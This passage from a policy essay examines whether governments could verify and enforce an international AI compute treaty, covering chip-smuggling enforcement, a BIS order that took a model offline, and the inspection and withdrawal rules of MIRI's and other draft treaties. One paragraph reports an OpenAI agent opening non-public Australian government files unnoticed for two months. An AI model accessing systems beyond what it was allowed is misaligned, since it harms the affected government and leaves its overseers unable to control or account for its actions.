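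Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argues that enforcement has improved. In his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he calls earlier penalties "anemic" and says officials used to rubber-stamp licenses. The agency's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. But the largest penalty in Mondaq's account, $252 million, concerned chipmaking equipment, not AI chips, so the total is weak evidence of how well the agency finds smuggled chips. Kessler also told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

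More staff would help only if their superiors let them investigate. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four anonymous people familiar with the agency's enforcement work. One said Commerce had opened 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and that its leaders cut them back after meetings with the company. The sources said frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false."

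The government's official journal shows that the Commerce Department added no companies to its trade blacklist between October 9, 2025 and mid-November 2026, CBS News reports in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The last full-year gap was in 2008. The blacklist is one of the fastest tools available because the government can use it without first convincing a court, as it must in a prosecution.

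### Fifty thousand chips that were hard to find

The other large case on Epoch AI's list involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department did not blacklist the company until November 23, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported blacklisting it for months but Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access*.

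Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's data centers itself and sent the results to BIS. But trade records showed that Nvidia's totals left out 50,000 of the chips Megaspeed had bought, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.

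Those chips may never have gone to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any, and Singapore ended its investigation without acting against the company. In a joint statement, the US Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against Megaspeed but said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Still, two years after the investigation began, no government had publicly accounted for the chips, and there were enough of them to threaten the highest caps. A treaty registry would therefore need to count chips itself as well as collect counts from manufacturers and owners.

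The two departments also say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's most advanced processors that November. A rival government that read only the official statement would believe Megaspeed had been cut off five months before those imports.

The case also shows how hard it can be to judge another country's sincerity. After Nvidia's chief lawyer called Kessler about Megaspeed in 2025, BIS staff had to send any requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, according to people familiar with the matter. The agency says it handles enforcement "strictly by the book." The Justice Department also asked BIS to pause its work on Megaspeed in late 2025, which could be a normal step in a criminal case. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts whether the agency was protecting a powerful company, overstretched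 or following procedure.

The US government also earns money from some of the chip sales it regulates. It receives 25 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*. A treaty partner would have good reason to ask for enforcement by an agency with no stake in those sales.

Members of Congress demanded explanations, and the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips. On November 16, BIS announced a rule on renting computing power from overseas data centers, which smuggling controls had not covered. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies that report on the chips' use. It could close a real gap, but it gives BIS five more countries to monitor.

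### Stopping a model within days

The US government can act quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and by Friday the model was offline. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attributes this to a private letter from BIS that restricted foreign access to the model. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, and some of its own employees had probably lost the right to use the model.

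A concern that users could bypass the model's safeguards apparently prompted the order, along with a phone call from Amazon's chief executive to the administration. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that he could not fully explain the order's legal basis without seeing the letter. He added that the government had classified its standards for evaluating models. He saw a good case for regulating such powerful models but thought the government needed a framework so that companies would know in advance what they could do.

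A treaty would need enforcement this fast. But the order stopped a well-known company from offering a public product, and users could see at once that it had worked. The case is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from training a model internally, and no evidence that it could find a hidden project.

The secrecy would also be a problem for a treaty partner. China could see that the model had gone offline, but not what rule it had broken or what Anthropic would have to change. China therefore could not predict whether the US government would act against the next American company that broke the same rule. Published criteria would make both governments' actions easier to judge.

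### An accord that binds nobody

The White House took a more public but much weaker step that September. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding." The signers say they believe each company should adopt four layers of controls and audits.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements negotiated by the US committee that reviews foreign investments, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Its writer, who led a team at that committee, says government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise worded that way. In the accord, the companies use the firmer "will" only when promising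 to meet regularly to set standards.

The article finds some promising ideas in the accord but criticizes it, rightly it seems, for leaving the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. The accord could still be useful if the meetings produced specific standards that Congress then made compulsory. Until then, a company could ignore all four layers without breaking any law, so a foreign government could not treat the accord as evidence that American companies were under control.

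### What laws can compel

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Developers know about these powers before they release a model, whereas Anthropic learned of its restrictions by letter after the release.

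The European rules would still cover only part of a treaty. They don't apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which is where a government would be most likely to hide a violation. The threat of losing European customers would also do little to deter a laboratory that doesn't sell in Europe.

Illinois has chosen a narrower tool, an audit law. Auditors can check whether a company follows its stated procedures, but they cannot search for undisclosed chips, so such a law would help most with companies the government already knows about. A state has no authority over chip exports or foreign data centers, so the federal government would still have to enforce those parts of a treaty.

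### When the developer doesn't know

All of these laws rely heavily on what companies report, and companies don't always know what their own systems are doing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian government files. OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, even though it controlled the agent and had far better access to the agent's activity than any regulator would have.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents could not have helped during those weeks, because the company did not know it had anything to report. A thousand chips can break MIRI's cap in about three weeks, so a company that took two months to notice a run started by its own agents would be far too late to prevent a treaty violation. Whole-lab inspection would have the same weakness if inspectors read only the records that employees had already thought to review. Companies would need software that searches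 the records continuously, and regulators would need to test whether it works.

This one case shows that a company can report honestly and still misinform its government and any treaty partner, but it can't show how often companies miss such incidents.

### What is known about China

The large Chinese market in smuggled chips is weak evidence about Beijing's ability to enforce a treaty. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China, so the authorities had no reason to close the nearly 100 stores that The New York Times found claiming to sell them in 2024. Some buyers may have been part of the state. American prosecutors allege that the customers in the $300 million case included the Chinese government, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, lists university purchases among the routes for restricted chips.

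Beijing has shown some control over what Chinese companies buy legally. After the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in July 2025, China restricted imports, and Epoch AI reports that sales did not resume. This suggests the government can make large companies give up useful hardware when it has its own reasons to. It is weaker evidence of control over small buyers, who may have turned to smuggled chips instead.

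China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent for finding hidden computing. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing that summer but was back above 20 percent by September. Mining uses different chips from AI, and the estimate depends on miners' apparent locations. Still, the rebound suggests that a national order can close large, visible sites faster than local officials can find hidden ones. Some local governments had benefited from selling electricity to miners, and they could have similar reasons to overlook an AI data center.

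China's customs records could also help a treaty body's inspectors trace chips that American officials have lost track of, because they include the Malaysian servers missing from Malaysia's export figures. But Beijing would have to be willing to share the records, and they would reveal which Chinese companies and institutions had bought the chips.

The United States is also more transparent about its enforcement than China. Much of the evidence about BIS comes from court filings, budget documents, an inspector general, Congress and officials who talked to reporters, and Chinese officials can read all of it. American officials have fewer public sources of this kind on Chinese enforcement, so they might trust China less even if the two countries' agencies performed equally well. American negotiators would therefore need more direct access to Chinese enforcement records than China would need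 to American ones, and the Chinese government could easily regard that as unfair.

### Building the capacity first

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, recommend verification research and also want the US government to know more about its own companies. They want Congress to protect employees who report problems and to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. Another of their seven areas is "state capacity," the government's ability to understand and respond to that research.

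They point to two bills that could provide some of this information. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, companies would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require reports even for models that companies never release.

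Fist and colleagues would ask, but not require, companies to share scientific details of their work, such as how they improve their algorithms. Voluntary sharing limits the risk of helping foreign competitors, but it would leave regulators with less information about the algorithmic progress that weakens a compute cap. *The Closing Window* would also require companies to report their chip stockpiles, information a treaty would need for its registry.

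These proposals would do more to improve a government's ability to enforce the rules than to ensure that it intends to. The FRONTIER Act's confidential reports would go to the department accused of stalling chip investigations. If the allegations are true, sending the same reports to a second agency could make them harder to suppress, as investigators reportedly kept some smuggling cases going by taking them to the FBI. The government could also preserve the reports in a form that foreign inspectors could later sample. It would then have several years of enforcement records to show a treaty partner, instead of asking that partner to trust an agency with no record.

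## What treaty plans do when compliance stays in doubt

Even several years of good enforcement records would not settle every suspicion, so a treaty also needs rules for members who cannot tell whether a rival is cheating. MIRI's agreement includes detailed rules for this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft treaty shares much of its wording with MIRI's agreement but gives the decisions to different people. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls on chips that would let authorities stop large training runs.

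| Question | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A member's complaint, intelligence or a whistleblower | The same | A mismatch in chip records, unusual chip use or a suspicious licence request |
| Who can order an inspection? | The United States and China, if both agree | At least 8 of 15 council members | An international body or national regulators |
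| What proof do they need? | "Credible information" to inspect, "credible evidence" to attack | The same | A judgment that the risk is high is enough to refuse a licence |
| What happens meanwhile? | Owners switch off declared chips that inspectors cannot verify | The same | Chips stop when they use up their licensed computing |
| What penalties follow? | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, then sabotage or military action | The same | Fines, trade sanctions, and loss of chips, parts and software |
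| How can a country leave? | With 12 months' notice, while giving up its chip clusters | The same | Its licensed chips would still need renewals |

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

Both treaty drafts put the burden of proof on whoever owns the chips. If the technical body decides that current methods cannot show what the chips at a declared site are doing, the owner must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Similarly, chip factories must stop making AI chips if monitors cannot track them.

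The drafts differ on training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's agreement, such a run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Under the book's treaty, a developer may start if the treaty agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes. A backlog of reviews would therefore delay training under MIRI's agreement but might let it start without a reply under the book's treaty.

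The strength of the shutdown rule depends on the body that applies it. MIRI's agreement lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block an order to switch off its own data center, which no single country could do under the book's treaty. Military sites would be the hardest case under both drafts, because both allow different checks at sensitive sites. MIRI's draft mentions less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues still expect those sites to show that they are complying, and acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

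Authorities cannot enforce a shutdown order on chips they have not found. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest addressing this with offline licensing. Each chip could perform a fixed number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down severely until an authority renewed its licence. The authority could approve renewals automatically in normal times, but refuse them if a chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned user. This could work without an internet connection, so a hidden cluster of licensed chips would eventually stop or slow down even if nobody found it.

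A firmware version might be ready within a year, but Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low, and someone might also forge licences. Their paper leaves open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the licences. For rival governments, who issues them matters more than the technology, because a government that controlled its own licences could keep renewing them. MIRI's agreement lists a similar tool that would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely, but the United States and China would both have to agree to use it.

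### Who can order an inspection

Evidence of a hidden site would come mostly from national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own spy service, which would be unprecedented, because they expect governments to have strong reasons to watch each other anyway. The body would receive whatever intelligence governments chose to share, and would pass everything it held, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. There is some precedent for using outside intelligence in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

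But evidence that convinces one government may not convince another, and an intelligence agency may refuse to reveal how it obtained the evidence. Neither draft defines the "credible information" that justifies an inspection, or explains how a council should weigh evidence it is not allowed to see.

The drafts differ most in their rules for approving a challenge inspection. MIRI's agreement requires consensus between the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The book's treaty has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected from different regions. Eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection, and no member would have a veto.

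Once an inspection is approved, both drafts give the suspected country 24 hours to grant access, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The 3 to 13 false alarms estimated earlier for large data centers worldwide would fit easily within that limit. But if a country had a third of the 100 to 300 false alarms estimated for smaller data centers, checking them all would take roughly two to five years. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but neither draft covers what happens if a country rejects every name.

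None of these rules helps if no government will make an accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post published by Uppsala University, report that governments have historically not used formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They propose that a treaty organization monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, so that an anomaly in the data could automatically trigger an inspection without an accusation from any government.

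Their claim is plausible, but they give no figures for it. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, and the three findings they report concern remote monitoring, satellites and other national surveillance, and who carries out inspections. The claim fits the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The convention's voting rule already favors these inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. The lack of requests cannot show whether members feared offending a great power, but it does suggest that changing the voting rule would not be enough.

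Much of the data for automatic triggers would come from the suspected country's own electricity companies and customs offices, which its government could order to falsify their records. The organization would also need experts to judge the anomalies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors for the existing nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Under MIRI's agreement, a trigger would achieve little unless it also removed the American and Chinese vetoes.

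### From complaints to attacks

Under both drafts, any member can complain about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because AI can change quickly. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining member can go to the council, which may collect documents and hold closed technical meetings.

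If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Those include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Neither draft gives the council a deadline for deciding whether there has been a violation.

A government can also take Protective Actions without waiting for the council. It needs credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will end. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterward.

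Under MIRI's agreement, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a suspected site in China, but not to sabotage it. The council could then condemn the sabotage only if the United States agreed. Scher and colleagues describe the threat openly because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement, and they stress that military action should be a last resort. But a worried government has more reason to use force if the suspected country can block an inspection. The book's treaty reduces this danger because a majority of the council could order the inspection or find the attack unjustified.

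Both drafts presume that unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove intent, but they do not extend that presumption to possessing undeclared chips. Neither draft makes clear whether a hidden cluster would justify an attack if nobody knew what it was being used for. Refusing an inspection is not on the list of breaches that allow a single government to act, though the council could treat a refusal as a violation and recommend action.

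The Compute Pause Button relies on economic penalties. Governments could fine companies, refuse export licences, or cut off a violator's access to chipmaking equipment and design software. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the body that tracks chips might have no formal authority over states and could only issue warnings for national regulators to act on. The penalties would hurt a country that still needed foreign suppliers much more than one that already had enough hidden chips.

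### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join an agreement led by the United States and China. Some would join for the security benefits or access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could put economic pressure on the rest. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing in member countries, but members could cut off that access too.

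Members could also take Protective Actions against countries outside the agreement, but could not demand challenge inspections there. The agreement encourages, but does not require, members to watch these countries. If one of them already had enough chips, and sanctions and diplomacy failed, members would have few options short of sabotage or force.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it produces most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed international status. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Governments would need to settle this before the AI agreement began, because otherwise monitors could not track most new chips from the factory.

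### Joining in stages

MIRI suggests milder steps before the full agreement, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. It would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Later, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centers. The full agreement would come in the fourth stage, followed by two final stages for solving the safety problems and then developing superintelligence safely.

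The early stages would let the two governments practice resolving doubts while less was at stake. If a data center were missing from a yearly report, the other government could ask about it without considering an attack. But Scher and colleagues give no test for moving from one stage to the next and do not explain what the governments should do if an early report looks false. They present the sequence as one possible path, not as a recommendation.

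The full agreement could create doubts at the start, even between honest governments. Members would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Yet in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Many governments would therefore probably miss the deadline for the smallest clusters, and the agreement includes no method for telling an honest delay from concealment.

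Separate deadlines for clusters of different sizes would be more realistic. One version would allow 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. But Scher and colleagues warn that staggered deadlines might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

### Leaving or ending the agreement

Both drafts have no end date, but a country may withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries can still take Protective Actions against it.

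These terms would discourage a country from leaving in order to race. They offer very little to a government that wants to leave because it thinks its rival is cheating. That government would have to give up its own chips while the rival kept any hidden ones, so it would probably break the agreement instead of leaving lawfully.

MIRI's replies to critics do not resolve this problem. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a secret project with many researchers and chips, but they are less sure about small research projects. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it could stop rogue states. But they admit that leaders may still have to choose between tolerating a possible covert project and ending the agreement, and they offer no rule for that choice. The agreement also does not specify how its two-member council would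 work if one member left.

Governments have left arms treaties over doubts like these. The United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, even though the treaty had provided for 13 years of inspections. Russia suspended its participation in New START and accused the United States of violations. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but they left these out of the draft to keep its deterrence minimal. The switches would stop a departing country from racing with its declared chips, but one mistaken accusation could destroy much of a country's AI industry.

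Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years by default. The conditions for loosening the limits would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. If no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

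If a dispute over compliance stays unresolved, the restrictions remain under MIRI's agreement, whereas under Finke's plan they expire unless governments agree to continue them. A fixed end date could persuade a suspicious government to wait instead of breaking the agreement, but it could also lift the limits before anyone had found out whether the suspicion was right. Finke's conditions would not show whether every country had obeyed the rules, because they test whether AI has become safer to develop.

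An agreement could also have no planned end. Finke thinks this follows from Aguirre's view that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI. International law would still let the parties end such a treaty by mutual consent. In narrow circumstances, a country could also leave because conditions had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks a non-member having a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

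Both drafts would let the head of the technical body change the compute thresholds immediately if new evidence suggested the existing limits were too loose. Keeping the change beyond 30 days would require American and Chinese approval under MIRI's agreement, or a majority of the council under the book's treaty.

### A suspected site with 20,000 chips

Suppose American analysts notice an unregistered building in China with cooling towers and a steady power load of about 20 MW. It might contain 20,000 H100s or be a cold-storage warehouse. The analysts think there is a 40 percent chance it is a hidden cluster.

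How serious that would be depends on the plan. The training times below use the same speed per chip as the earlier estimates for hidden sites.

| Plan | Would such a cluster be too large? | Time to reach the plan's training figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement and the book's treaty | Yes, 1,250 times the limit for undeclared clusters | 28 hours (10²⁴ FLOP) |
| Compute Pause Button | It sets no fixed size limit | 12 days (10²⁵ FLOP) |
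| A Narrow Path | Yes, about twice the speed limit | 3.2 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Keep the Future Human | No, about a fifth of the speed limit, but large enough to be regulated | 3.2 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |

Under *A Narrow Path*, finding the chips would be enough to prove a violation. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a site of this size could be legal if the owner had followed the rules for regulated clusters, so inspectors would also need to examine the site's records and how it was used. Both plans would give governments years to investigate before the site could break the training cap.

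Under MIRI's agreement, the United States sends a complaint, and within five days China replies that the building is a warehouse. If it is really a data center, it could have performed more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, over four times the cap. The United States then asks for a challenge inspection. If China agrees, inspectors can enter within 24 hours, and the two governments could settle the matter in about a week.

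But the right to search vehicles leaving the site begins only when the council orders the inspection, so China would already have had five days' warning. The United States could skip the complaint and request an inspection at once, but China, as a council member, would still learn of the request. Removing 20,000 chips would mean moving about 2,500 eight-chip servers, which satellites might detect.

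If China refuses the inspection, the council can do nothing more without its vote. Refusing would make China look guiltier without proving anything. If a government with a hidden cluster would refuse 90 percent of the time, and an innocent one protecting other secrets would refuse 30 percent of the time, a refusal would raise the chance of a hidden cluster from 40 to 67 percent. The government in Carlsmith's example that cared only about survival would still prefer to hold back, because 67 percent is below its limit of 80 percent. The one with a 26 percent limit would already have wanted to race at 40 percent, before the refusal.

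The United States could then impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. It could also wait for an informant, or argue that its evidence justified sabotage. At 67 percent confidence, it would still have a one in three chance of attacking a harmless building. If it instead gave notice to leave the treaty, the suspected site could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP during the 12-month notice period, while the United States was giving up its own clusters.

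Under the book's treaty, the complaint would proceed the same way, but China could not block the inspection alone. Approval requires a majority of the whole council, so if Britain and France supported the United States and Russia supported China, the United States would need five of the ten elected members. Abstaining would have the same effect as voting against. Members that depended on trade with China could therefore help block the inspection without openly taking China's side.

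If the vote succeeded and China still refused access, the council could find a violation by majority vote and call for sanctions or Protective Actions. The United States would then have much stronger international support than if it acted alone. If the vote failed, the United States would face nearly the same choices as under MIRI's agreement.

A completed inspection might not end the dispute. If inspectors found only frozen food, the United States might still suspect that China had moved the chips, especially if sales records showed that 20,000 were missing. Neither draft has a rule for closing a case or for deciding when a government may demand another inspection of the same site.
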